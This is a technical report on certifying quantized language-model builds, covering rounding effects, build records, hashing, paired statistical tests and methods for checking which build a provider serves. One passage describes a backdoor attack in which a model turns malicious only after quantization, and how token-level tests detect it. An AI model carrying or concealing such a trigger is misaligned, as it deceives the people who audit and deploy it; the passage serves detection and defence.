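# Evidence standards for certifying quantized AI models before release

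## What quantization changes and what a certificate would claim

Quantization makes an AI model smaller and cheaper to run by storing its numbers with fewer bits. A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Developers have usually trained and released these weights at 16 bits each. At 4 bits each, they take up about a quarter of the memory, often little enough to fit on a single graphics card.

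Published test results often describe the 16-bit model, but many people run a lower-precision version. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) examined the public registries from which people download models to run on their own machines. The typical download stores 2 to 8 bits per weight. A registry operator or a volunteer has converted it from the model that its developers evaluated, and Patodiya found no record of a functional test in the registry pages or file metadata. Of 305 files in the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, seven, all low-bit versions of small models, solved at most six of 164 programming tasks, although higher-precision versions of the same models worked.

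Outright breakage is therefore uncommon. A subtler problem is a model that still works but has changed in some respects and not others. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) compared a small model, Qwen3-4B, with its 4-bit version on 300 items per test. Accuracy on a truthfulness test moved by less than half a point, but compliance with requests to deceive rose from 42.67% to 53.67%.

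### How rounding changes an answer

Quantizing the weights 0.31, -0.12 and 0.70 with a step of 0.1 means dividing each weight by the step and rounding to the nearest whole number, which gives 3, -1 and 7. The file stores these small integers and the step, which a whole group of weights shares. To run the model, the software multiplies each integer by the step and gets 0.3, -0.1 and 0.7, so the hundredths lost in rounding are not recovered.

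Four bits can represent only 16 different values. With a step of 0.1, those values could cover the range from -0.8 to 0.7. A group of weights with a wider spread needs a bigger step, which leads to bigger rounding errors.

Errors of this size matter when two candidate tokens are close. A model scores each candidate by multiplying weights by inputs and adding up the products. Suppose the inputs are 1, 2 and 1, and two words compete:

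| | Original weights | Score | Rounded weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word A | 0.31, -0.12, 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.3, -0.1, 0.7 | 0.80 |
| Word B | 0.24, 0.12, 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.70 |

The original model picks B and the rounded one picks A, though no weight moved by more than 0.04. In a real model, the errors pass through dozens of layers before they reach the final scores. Once one token differs, the model generates the rest of the answer from different text, so a near-tie early in the answer can lead to a different conclusion. When the original model scores one token far above the others, the same errors usually don't change the choice.

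The placement of the grid matters as well as the number of bits. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) compares grids centred on zero with grids fitted to the actual range of the weights. If the weights run from -0.8 to 1.2, a centred grid has to span -1.2 to 1.2, including a stretch where no weights lie, so its step is 1.2 times as large as the fitted grid's. Rounding errors spread roughly evenly within a step, so their variance is the square of the step, divided by 12. The centred grid therefore produces 1.2 squared, or 1.44, times as much error variance in a layer's output. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 4 bits, the fitted grid kept 88.4% of the 16-bit model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, and the centred grid kept 82.5%, although people would call both models "the 4-bit version".

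### What gets rounded, and how

Engineers usually round a model's weights, but they can also round two kinds of numbers that arise while the model runs. Activations are the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer. The key-value cache stores results for the text so far, so the software doesn't have to recompute them for every new token.

Rounding the weights saves memory. Rounding the activations as well can save time, because some chips do arithmetic faster when both numbers are low-precision. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a developer's report on a family of open models, compares three versions of a 375-billion-parameter model that have the same 4-bit weights but different activation precision. All three save the same amount of memory, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips use 4-bit multiplication only when the weights and activations are both 4-bit.

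Operators can set the cache's precision in the serving software without touching the weight file, so it is easy to overlook. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) quantized the cache and the attention computation (the step that relates each token to earlier ones) of Llama-3.1 8B Instruct and measured a 0.79% drop in accuracy. More aggressive quantization can reduce accuracy far more. *Unleashing Low-Bit Inference on Ascend NPUs* (2026) reports that, with a 4-bit cache on top of weight and activation quantization, one model's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 87.9% to 76.9% with one 4-bit format and to below 0.1% with another.

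GPTQ and AWQ are methods for deciding how to round a model's weights. GPTQ rounds weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to offset the error so far. AWQ uses activations to find the weights that matter most and rescales them before rounding to reduce their rounding error. Both need calibration data, a sample of text to run through the model. According to earlier work that Helcig and colleagues cite, such methods can lower accuracy by 3 to 5% on some complex tasks at 4 bits.

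NF4 is a 4-bit number format whose 16 levels are packed more densely near zero, where most weights lie. FP8 is an 8-bit floating-point format with finer spacing for small numbers than for large ones. It tends to degrade a model less than NF4 does. In the safety tests of *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), FP8 was among the best performers and often matched the full-precision model, although nearly all the quantization methods lowered safety on a multilingual set of harmful requests.

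GGUF is the file format used by Ollama and by llama.cpp, the software beneath it. Its quantization levels have names such as Q8_0 and Q4_K_M. Q4_K_M gives different parts of the model different precision, so the 4 is only approximate. The person making the file may also use an importance matrix, a set of activation statistics from a calibration text that the software uses to choose which rounding errors to avoid. The level has the same name either way, but the results can differ drastically. Patodiya quantized the same Qwen2.5-Coder-3B weights at three low levels, with and without the matrix. The versions made with it solved between 76 and 113 of 164 programming tasks, while those made without it solved none.

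The same quantization level does not affect every model equally. In the developer's own measurements, reported in *K2-Horizon*, a 32-billion-parameter model matched or exceeded its 16-bit scores at Q4_K_M, while a 7-billion-parameter model lost 2.1 points and a 3.7-billion-parameter model lost 6.9.

### Models released in low precision

So far, developers have trained models and someone has rounded them afterwards, which is called post-training quantization. Developers now release some large open models in low precision from the start.

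OpenAI did this in August 2025 with gpt-oss, its pair of open-weight models. Both are mixture-of-experts models, meaning that many of their layers consist of parallel sub-networks called experts, only a few of which process any given token. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the later stage of training used expert weights in MXFP4, a format that takes 4.25 bits per weight (4 for the weight itself and 0.25 for its share of an 8-bit scale common to 32 weights). The experts hold more than 90% of the parameters. OpenAI's download page, *gpt-oss-120b*, adds that the company ran all its evaluations with the same quantization.

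Moonshot AI took a similar approach with Kimi K2 Thinking. According to the company's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*, quantization often causes substantial losses in reasoning models because they write very long answers. The company therefore used quantization-aware training, which simulates the rounding during training so that the weights can adapt to it, and reported every benchmark at 4 bits. Models called "natively 4-bit" can still have parts in other formats. According to *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking leave the attention weights, the router that picks experts, and the vocabulary's input and output tables out of the 4-bit format.

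These models are tested and released at the same precision, at least when the developer's own file is used. But evaluators may lose the usual baseline, a full-precision version of the model. *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models* explains that the developer keeps the weights in full precision during quantization-aware training, but the developer need not publish that copy. Even if it did, those weights were trained to work with rounding, so running them unrounded would not necessarily give the model that ordinary 16-bit training would have produced. SemiAnalysis lists DeepSeek V4 as a mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, and even its base checkpoints, the versions before instruction training, as 8-bit.

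Outsiders can still quantize such a model further, or differently, and compare the result with what the developer released. *Kimi K3 W4AFP8* converted one 4-bit format into another and reported four benchmark scores within two standard errors of the published ones. That comparison provides some evidence about the effect of the conversion, but not about how either version compares with a 16-bit model.

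### What a certificate would say

A certificate is a statement by a named party that a named build met a stated requirement on stated evidence. A build is one exact deployable version, defined by its weight file, number format, serving software and settings. Neither "Qwen3-32B" nor "Qwen3-32B, 4-bit" is specific enough to name one. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) registers each quantized version as a separate artifact, with an explicit link to its parent, and does not let it inherit the parent's identity, because otherwise the served model can easily differ from the audited one.

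Two files with the same label can behave differently. When *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested Llama-3.2-1B on rare words, one provider's Q4_K_M build lost 5.0% and another's gained 1.7%. The providers' 16-bit files already gave different answers, so quantization may not be the only cause. The cause hardly matters to someone deciding whether a certificate covers the file on their disk.

A useful certificate would also state the limits of its evidence, as NVIDIA does in the notes to its 4-bit version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The release includes components for speculative decoding, in which a lightweight predictor drafts tokens for the main model to check. NVIDIA warns that it did not run these components during validation and that users should verify them before enabling them.

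A certificate for a quantized model could make one of three claims, and evidence for one is not enough to support another.

**The build behaves like its baseline, within a margin.** The evidence is a comparison of the build with its baseline, the higher-precision model, on the same test items. Before testing, the certifier has to set the margin, which is the largest difference that would be immaterial. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims of equivalence and found that none had a margin set in advance.

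The certifier also has to say what "behaves like" means. Helcig and colleagues distinguish two senses. A task-lossless model keeps its benchmark accuracy within the original's run-to-run variation. A distribution-lossless model assigns nearly the same probabilities to each next token, which they measure by overlap. If the original gives two tokens 60% and 40% and the quantized model gives them 50% each, the overlap is 50 plus 40, or 90%. They ask for an average of at least 99%. With their method, some models met the accuracy standard with as few as 3.3 bits per weight, while the stricter standard took 5 to 6. Even with 99% overlap per token, only about 37% of 100-token answers would match from start to finish if disagreements fell independently.

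**The build meets an absolute threshold.** For example, it must solve at least 9 of 15 programming tasks or fulfill at most a certain share of harmful requests. Checking this requires no baseline, so it is the natural claim for a model released only in low precision.

A build can meet one of these two requirements and fail the other. Patodiya found that 12 versions of one small coding model, including the 16-bit version, solved between 1 and 6 of 15 tasks. Six of them counted as healthy relative to their high-precision counterparts because those counterparts performed just as badly. Conversely, Agnihotri and colleagues' 4-bit model fulfilled 19.00% of a set of unsafe requests, compared with 14.67% for the baseline. It would pass a 20% ceiling but fail a requirement to stay within two percentage points of the baseline.

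Some acceptance rules look absolute but are relative to the baseline. *CompressionBench* (2026), a test of how well coding agents compress models, accepts a compressed model if its mean accuracy on three benchmarks is at least 0.8 of the 16-bit model's. Fixing the cutoff in advance is good practice, but this cutoff is generous because it allows a model to lose up to a fifth of the baseline accuracy.

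A certificate could claim that **a specified failure does not occur**, for example that no input from a defined set makes the quantized model give instructions the baseline refuses to give. Averages are the wrong evidence for this claim. If a tester draws 300 random prompts and sees no failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, and attackers do not choose prompts at random. The claim needs either a deliberate search for failures, which can refute it but never fully establish it, or a mathematical proof covering every input in the set.

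A certifier has to test the same property it makes a claim about. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) compared output quality with refusal of harmful requests across six models and many quantized versions of them. In nine cases, quality held steady or improved while the refusal rate fell by at least 10 percentage points. A certificate based only on the quality scores would have missed these drops.

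### Whether such a certificate exists

No recognised certificate specific to quantized language models appears to exist as of October 2026, although a private or little-known scheme could easily have been missed. Pasfield (2025), in *Powering LLM Regulation through Data*, complained that systems built on language models in general lack standardised certification. Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2026), in *A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications*, have since proposed a scheme for certifying applications, but not the models themselves.

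The nearest commercial offering is probably BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models*, in which the British standards and certification company tests a customer's model against defined, measurable criteria. A customer could presumably submit a quantized build, but BSI does not mention quantization in its description. The nonprofit Fairly Trained has certified a language model, as Mealey's reported in *Accrediting Group Certifies 1st Large Language Model Trained On 'Clean' Data*, but that certificate concerns consent to the use of the training data, which quantization does not affect.

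## Recording the exact build and checking that it is the one served

Compressed versions of a model usually inherit the test results of the full-precision original. Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, objects that an evaluation is valid only for the artifact it was run on. He proposes that evaluations name the deployed configuration, which would take little effort.

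His complaint applies less to models such as gpt-oss and Kimi K2 Thinking, whose developers tested the versions they released. But other companies also convert and serve these models, and the developers' results don't automatically apply to those companies' versions.

Ferrara's evidence concerns stereotypes in open-ended answers. Kübler and colleagues found a starker case in ordinary benchmarks. They ran a 4-bit file of Llama-3.3 70B Instruct on vLLM, a serving engine (software that loads a model and answers requests). It scored 17.70%, while the 16-bit baseline scored 57.15%. Rounding probably doesn't explain the 39-point loss, since 4-bit versions of two smaller models lost only 1.73 and 0.87 points in the same experiments. When they spot-checked the 70B file on a second engine, Hugging Face's Transformers, the drop was much smaller, which they took as a sign of a bug in vLLM. Because they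 did only a spot check and not a full rerun, the loss due to rounding alone remains unknown.

The same file was therefore badly broken under one engine but apparently usable under another. A certificate that named only the file could have been right for some users and wrong for others. A tester who used only vLLM might have rejected a sound file.

### How many bits a build really has

The measurements in *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026), the preprint behind Ferrara's article, do not support his claim that labels such as "4-bit" understate a build's compression by a factor of 3 to 14. He read the size and number format of every block of weights in each file, then divided the total size by the number of parameters. For example, a model with 27 billion parameters and 17.7 gigabytes of weights has 17.7 × 8 / 27, or about 5.2, bits per weight.

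The last two columns below follow from his measurements:

| Build | Bits on the label | Measured bits per weight | Excess over the label | Compression from 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, UD-Q4_K_XL | 4 | 5.235 | 31% | 3.1 times |
| Qwen3.6-27B, UD-IQ2_XXS | 2 | 2.789 | 39% | 5.7 times |
| Qwen3.6-27B, Bonsai Q1_0 | 1 | 1.128 | 13% | 14.2 times |
| Gemma-4-31B, UD-Q4_K_XL | 4 | 4.901 | 23% | 3.3 times |
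| Gemma-4-31B, UD-IQ2_XXS | 2 | 2.220 | 11% | 7.2 times |

The factor of 3 to 14 is the total compression from the 16-bit original, not the error in the labels. The label errors are much smaller, 11 to 40% by Ferrara's count. The builds have more bits than their labels suggest, so they are less compressed than a reader would assume.

The excess comes from mixed precision, as in Q4_K_M files. One "2-bit" build mixed nine number formats. Most of its weights had 2.14 bits each, the attention weights 3.55 and the output layer 4.53.

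The smaller error still matters for certification. The two UD-IQ2_XXS builds have the same label, but the Qwen build has about a quarter more bits per weight than the Gemma one. Testing a "4-bit" build that really has 5.2 bits per weight reveals little about a competitor's "4-bit" build that has 4.25. An average also doesn't show how precision varies across the model, so a record should give the precision of each main part as well as the overall figure.

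Even a complete record of the file does not show the precision at which the model computes. Ferrara points out that two byte-identical files can run at different precision, because the serving software determines whether multiplication uses 16-bit or 4-bit arithmetic. He therefore recorded which low-level routines the software had selected for every run.

### What the record has to contain

A build record should let someone else assemble the same build and confirm that it matches. The record is based on the hash, a short string computed from a file's contents. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash, so two people can confirm that they have the same file by comparing a few dozen characters.

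| Item | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Source weights | Publisher, version and a hash of every file |
| Quantized weights | A hash of every file |
| Method | Quantization tool and version, number formats, group size, parts left at higher precision |
| Calibration data | The texts or a hash of them, how many the tool used, and the seed that selected them |
| Real precision | Measured average bits per weight, with a breakdown by part |
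| Numbers rounded at run time | Precision of the key-value cache and of the activations |
| Serving software | Name, version, launch settings and selected low-level routines |
| Hardware | Type and number of chips, and how the model is split across them |
| Prompt handling | Chat template, tokenizer files, system prompt and tool-call parser |
| Sampling | Temperature, other sampling settings and maximum answer length |

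The hash of the quantized file identifies which file was tested, and the entries for source, method and calibration data record how it was made. An outsider can use those entries to repeat the conversion. Simple rounding should reproduce the file exactly. A method that runs calibration texts through the model may not, because small numerical differences between machines can change a weight to the neighbouring value. If the files differ with such a method, the outsider would need to compare the weights, because a mismatch alone would not prove that the record is false.

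Some of the most important settings to record are outside the weight file, so a hash of the weights would not reveal a change to them. The 8-bit cache that lowered Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy by 0.79% flipped the result on 9.03% of test items, compared with 1.31% when Kübler and colleagues reran the baseline.

Hardware seems to matter less. Moving the baseline from Nvidia's H100 chips to older A100s flipped 2.73% of items, and running it on one chip rather than eight flipped 2.40%. Neither change significantly reduced accuracy. For this model at least, the hardware entry is useful mainly to people who want to reproduce individual answers.

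The chat template, the pattern that turns a conversation into the single string of text that the model reads, can determine whether a model works well or fails. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes running Kimi K2 on version 0.11.0 of the engine in a test of tool calling, in which a model asks for an outside function such as a web search. Moonshot's own service made 1,286 valid tool calls in response to 4,000 requests, while the model on vLLM made 218.

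Much of the trouble came from a missing marker for the start of the model's turn. The template could add the marker, but vLLM discarded the setting that enabled it, so the model often continued the user's text. In other cases vLLM converted an empty message into a list, and the template printed the list's raw code into the prompt. After Moonshot changed the template and the tokenizer settings, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. The repair did not change the weights, so their hash would have stayed the same.

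The system prompt, an operator's standing instructions to the model, also belongs in the record because it can change what the model agrees to do. A refusal rate measured with one system prompt may not hold with another.

Some publishers already provide part of this information. The download page for *Kimi K3 W4AFP8*, a third-party conversion, gives a launch command that specifies an 8-bit cache, the software routines for attention and the parsers for reasoning and tool calls. It also states the group size and the default sampling settings. These are instructions for running the model, so a certifier would still need to know whether the evaluation used the same settings.

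Serving engines change often, so a certificate tied to one version would lapse with every update. A certifier could instead list several accepted configurations and require a short retest before adding another. This is safer than ignoring the version, as the 70B file shows.

### Testing a service by its answers

People who download a model can hash the file to check which build they have, but people who use it through a provider's API see only its answers. The provider has an incentive to serve a lower-precision build, which saves money, and may not disclose it.

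Asking a model how it was quantized is not a reliable check. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models could often name their family or developer, but answered questions about their size or quantization correctly less than 5% of the time. They also trained classifiers to tell the answers of 8-bit models from those of the originals, but accuracy stayed around 50%, about the same as guessing.

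A single answer contains too little information, but many answers together can reveal a difference. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test on this basis. It works as follows:

1. The tester chooses a set of prompts and fixes the sampling settings. In the main experiments, the prompts were 25 snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages, which the model had to continue.
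2. The tester runs the reference weights on a trusted machine and collects several answers to each prompt, typically ten.
3. The tester collects the same number of answers from the service.
4. For pairs of answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same token. This gives three averages: for pairs within the reference sample, for pairs within the service's sample, and for pairs with one answer from each.
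5. The test statistic is the sum of the first two averages minus twice the third.
6. To see how large a value chance could produce, the tester shuffles the answers between the two samples many times and recomputes the statistic. If the real value is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the service differs from the reference.

Suppose pairs of reference answers agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, pairs from the service at 14, and pairs with one answer from each at 10. The statistic is 12 + 14 - (2 × 10) = 6. If the service were running the reference model, all three averages would be about equal and the statistic would be close to zero.

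The power of such a test is the probability that it detects a real difference. Gao and colleagues measured a median power of 77.4% with ten answers per prompt, across several models and alterations, including quantization and watermarking (hiding a statistical signal in the text so the provider can recognise it later).

The test has a serious weakness that this median does not reflect. Many services return plain text without showing how it divides into tokens, so the tester has to compare characters, which is harder. Under these conditions, the test always detected a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B but detected an 8-bit version only 7% of the time, barely above the 5% false alarm rate the researchers had set. Cai and colleagues also found little power to detect 8-bit versions of small models.

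In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider. The endpoints covered four Llama models and nine providers, and no audit cost more than a dollar. To be fair to providers, the researchers flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of the published weights. They flagged 11 of the 31, including all four run by Perplexity.

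A flag could result from quantization, a watermark, different sampling settings or a bug, and it does not show which. It also does not show that the service is worse. On a set of programming tasks, the size of the statistical difference was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy. Some deviations were still large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model.

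A pass is also hard to interpret. Together AI was one of only two providers that disclosed changes likely to affect the output, in its case quantization, yet all its endpoints passed. It may not have quantized those particular models, or the test may have missed mild quantization. (Liang is a co-founder of the company, which the paper discloses.)

The tester should take reference answers from the certified quantized build, run as its record specifies, because a comparison with the 16-bit original could flag an honest provider. The test also relies on the provider treating the auditor like any other customer. Cai and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider might recognise test queries or use the cheaper model for only part of its traffic. Audits are therefore more informative if they continue over time and use varied prompts that resemble ordinary use.

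### Replaying the answers token by token

A stricter check would run the same prompt on a trusted copy of the model and require the same answer, but a server running the correct build would often fail it. Computers round after every addition, so the order in which a chip adds numbers slightly affects the result, and that order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt through the same engine gave 80 different answers, even though the model was set to choose the highest-scoring token every time.

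Their method, Token-DiFR, tolerates these differences by measuring how far each token is from the one the trusted copy would have chosen. Serving engines choose each token by adding a random number to every candidate's score and picking the highest total. A seed determines the random numbers. If the provider and the verifier use the same seed, they add the same numbers, so any disagreement the method measures must come from the scores.

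The verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's finished answer through the trusted copy in one pass, which is quicker than generating the answer again. At each position, the verifier adds the shared random numbers to the scores and finds the winner. If the provider returned the same token, the divergence is zero. Otherwise it is the gap between the two totals:

divergence = (score + noise of the verifier's token) - (score + noise of the provider's token)

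Here the noise is the random number multiplied by the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance affects the choice. If the verifier's totals for three tokens are 5.4, 5.3 and 3.4, a provider that returned the second token would have a divergence of 0.1, which ordinary numerical noise could explain. Returning the third would give a divergence of 2.0, which is much harder to explain that way. The verifier caps extreme divergences, averages them over many tokens and compares the result with averages from runs known to be honest.

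Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. Between machines running the model as specified, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Token-DiFR distinguished 4-bit versions from the 16-bit reference almost perfectly within 300 tokens, about the length of one long answer. Detecting an 8-bit cache, a subtler change, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

The result depends on which differences the verifier accepts as honest. For one model, Hugging Face's engine diverged from vLLM about as much as an 8-bit cache did, although both engines were running the same 16-bit weights. The researchers left those runs out of their main set of honest examples. They note that users must decide whether such a difference is acceptable. A certifier could decide this in advance by listing the permitted engines in the build record.

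*Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* (2026) studies an attack in which a model looks normal at full precision and becomes malicious once someone quantizes it. With a full-precision reference, the Token-DiFR test also flagged honest 4-bit deployments as adversarial, because it is sensitive to any quantization. When the researchers compared each deployment with a clean baseline at the same precision, the false alarms disappeared and the test still flagged every malicious version.

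The perfect score comes from tests on three small models and two 4-bit formats, so it may not carry over to larger models or other attacks. A more secure conclusion is that a verifier needs to know the provider's declared precision and have a trusted copy of that build.

Token-DiFR requires the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models, but the developers can use it to check their own servers. The provider also has to accept a seed from the customer and disclose how it samples. Without that cooperation, a verifier can request answers at temperature zero, which involves no random sampling, but a dishonest provider might handle those requests differently from ordinary ones. The researchers have not tested the method with speculative decoding.

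Providers willing to change their software can send compressed fingerprints of the model's activations with the answers. In the same study, two tokens were then enough to detect 4-bit quantization. But the fingerprints show only that the right model processed the text. Someone could generate the text another way and run the model over it afterwards, so a verifier who also wants to check how the answer was generated would still need Token-DiFR.

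### Verification by the model's developer

Developers of open-weight models have their own reason to check how other companies serve their models, since users may blame the model for a provider's mistakes. Moonshot AI runs the best-documented programme, the K2 Vendor Verifier. It sends a fixed set of prompts to the provider and compares the tool-call decisions with those of Moonshot's official service, according to EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit with its own version of the test. Moonshot AI announced in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* that it had extended the programme to that 4-bit reasoning model.

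The main measure is an F1 score, which combines the share of the provider's tool calls that the official service also made with the share of the official service's calls that the provider also made. If each makes 100 calls, 80 of them on the same prompts, both shares and the F1 score are 80%. Karvonen and colleagues report that some providers reached only 61 to 72% similarity to Moonshot's reference.

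With the release of Kimi K2.6, Moonshot published a broader Kimi Vendor Verifier. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that users had reported odd benchmark scores, many of which turned out to result from incorrect sampling settings. The company then found widespread differences between its own service and those of other providers. The new programme has six parts:

- a preliminary check that the service enforces the required sampling settings, which a provider must pass before going further
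- a five-minute test of reading text in images
- a broader test of image handling
- a set of competition mathematics problems with very long answers
- the tool-call comparison
- a software engineering test, which Moonshot has not released because it depends on a separate test environment

The mathematics test is the most relevant to quantization. Moonshot chose it because long answers expose cache bugs and quantization damage that short benchmarks miss. The full set took about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers, which a provider or certifier can afford but most customers cannot. Moonshot also plans to publish providers' results and give them early access to new models so they can test their systems before release.

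These tests are good at finding faulty deployments, but they do not identify the build. A provider could score well with a different quantization. It could also score below Moonshot's official service with exactly the right weights, because that service adds processing around the model. According to vLLM, the service rewrites the labels of earlier tool calls into the format the model expects and blocks calls to tools that the user has not offered. For a certificate, the developer's tests would be useful evidence of correct operation, alongside a direct comparison with the certified build.

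### Signed provenance

A hash can show that two files are identical, but not who made them. To show that, the publisher adds a digital signature by signing the file's hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed this hash and that the file has not changed since. The publisher can sign the build record in the same way, linking the quantized file to the hash of its source weights and the method that produced it.

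Signing a quantized model protects users from files that someone has swapped or altered after publication. It also lets users trace a conversion back to the party responsible. Both benefits depend on how well the publisher guards the signing key and on whether users know which key belongs to whom.

A signature proves where a file came from but doesn't show how the model behaves. The seven nearly useless files that Patodiya found in Ollama's library would have been just as broken with valid signatures. If a publisher signed a model built to turn malicious after quantization, every signature from the source weights to the 4-bit file could be genuine. Similarly, a signed build record shows who vouches for the stated calibration data but doesn't prove that the publisher used that data.

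A signature on a file also does not show which file a remote server has loaded. Cai and colleagues discuss trusted execution environments as a way to verify this. These are protected areas of a processor that can produce a signed statement about the software inside them. If that statement covers the weights and settings, a customer can compare it with the certified build. The customer must trust the chip's manufacturer, and the provider must install suitable hardware and agree to use it.

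Cryptographic proofs of the computation could remove the need for trusted hardware, but they are far too slow for routine use. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that took about 44 minutes to prove the computation of a single token by a 7-billion-parameter model.

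## Testing whether the quantized model has lost accuracy

Once a certifier knows exactly which build it is testing, it can run that build and the 16-bit baseline on the same benchmark and compare their scores. But the two overall scores are not enough to tell a small real loss from chance. The certifier also needs the per-item outputs (each model's answer and score for every question) to see where the two models differ.

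### Losses, gains and flips

Suppose both models answer the same 1,000 questions, with these results:

| | Quantized model right | Quantized model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline right** | 460 | 60 |
| **Baseline wrong** | 40 | 440 |

The baseline scores 52% and the quantized model 50%. A flip is a question that only one of the two models gets right. This table has 60 losses, which only the baseline got right, and 40 gains, which only the quantized model got right. Two figures summarise them:

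- flip rate = (losses + gains) / questions = 100 / 1,000 = 10%
- net accuracy change = (gains - losses) / questions = -20 / 1,000 = -2 points

The same 2-point drop could also come from 20 losses and no gains, a flip rate of only 2%. Far fewer of the quantized model's answers would then have changed, but the evidence of a real drop in accuracy would be much stronger.

### The McNemar test

To test whether accuracy has fallen, Kübler and colleagues use a version of McNemar's 1947 test, which ignores the 900 questions on which the models agree. If the two models are equally accurate, each of the 100 flips is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of 60 or more losses would then be about 2.8%, so the p-value is 0.028. By the usual convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence of a loss.

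This version of the test is one-sided because it checks only for a loss of accuracy, and exact because it uses the coin-toss probabilities instead of an approximation to them.

A tester who treated the two scores as independent would miss the loss. Each score has a variance of about 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000, so the standard error of the difference would be the square root of twice that, or about 2.2 points, which is larger than the 2-point drop. This overstates the noise, because a hard set of questions lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference between them. With paired results, the standard error is roughly √(flip rate / number of questions), or √(0.1 / 1,000), which is 1 point.

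The choice of statistical test changed the conclusion in *Compress and Forget* (Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati, 2026). The experiment tested whether small models could report the latest value of a fact, such as a person's occupation, after a series of updates. At one difficulty level, the 8-bit version of Mistral-7B had 46 losses and 25 gains. A paired test gave a p-value of 0.018, while a test that ignored the pairing gave 0.41. For Phi-3.5-mini, with 35 losses and 14 gains, the p-values were 0.004 and 0.20.

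Showing that two models are equally accurate requires an equivalence test, with a margin set in advance. A high p-value from a standard significance test is not enough, since a small test can easily miss a real loss.

### Combining several benchmarks

Certifiers will usually run several benchmarks and need one decision from them. Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to combine the results:

- **Pooled test.** The tester adds up the losses and gains from every benchmark and runs the McNemar test on the totals. Large benchmarks count for more.
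- **Max drop test.** For each benchmark, the tester takes the share of flips that are losses, subtracts 0.5 and divides by √(0.25 / flips). The largest result becomes the test statistic. Since the largest of several numbers is often high by chance, the tester simulates fair coin tosses for all the benchmarks and counts how often the largest simulated value is at least as high.
- **Fisher's method.** The tester runs a separate McNemar test on each benchmark, adds up the natural logarithms of the p-values and multiplies the sum by -2. With six benchmarks, the tester compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with 12 degrees of freedom. Several fairly low p-values can add up to strong evidence.

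In the researchers' simulations, the pooled test was best at detecting an accuracy loss spread across all benchmarks, and the max drop test was best when accuracy fell on only one. Fisher's method ranked second in both cases. They flag a build if any of the three p-values is below 0.05. In theory this could raise the false alarm rate from 5% to as much as 15%, although the simulated rate was usually lower.

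Combined scores can also hide a serious loss on one kind of task. In Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati's experiment, Qwen2.5-7B's overall accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 96.5% at 4 bits, but its accuracy on items that updated the same fact 64 times fell from 81.0% to 68.3%. On those items, 40 answers changed from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right. Phi-3.5-mini's overall accuracy rose at 4 bits, but its accuracy on one set of harder items fell by nearly 8 points. A certifier should therefore report the result for each benchmark as well as the combined result, and break results down by difficulty where possible.

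### Measured losses at 4 and 8 bits

Kübler and colleagues applied their tests to quantized versions of Llama and Mistral models, most of which Red Hat had published. They used six benchmarks with 25,282 items in total, covering reasoning puzzles, graduate-level science, instruction following, difficult mathematics, academic knowledge and reasoning about stories. For the 70B model they left out the mathematics benchmark, leaving 20,282 items, because a problem with reading the answers had brought even the baseline's score close to zero.

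| Model | Numbers at lower precision | Losses | Gains | Flip rate | Net loss (points) | Pooled p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | 12.63% | 1.73 | below 0.00001 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 8-bit weights | 577 | 549 | 4.45% | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 8-bit integer weights and activations | 946 | 941 | 7.46% | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | FP8 weights and activations | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.71% | -0.04 | 0.60 |
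| Llama-3.1 8B | FP8 cache and attention | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.03% | 0.79 | 0.00002 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 8-bit integer weights and activations | 485 | 362 | 4.18% | 0.61 | 0.00001 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | FP8 cache and attention | 453 | 395 | 4.18% | 0.29 | 0.025 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 4-bit weights | 1,454 | 1,235 | 10.64% | 0.87 | 0.00001 |

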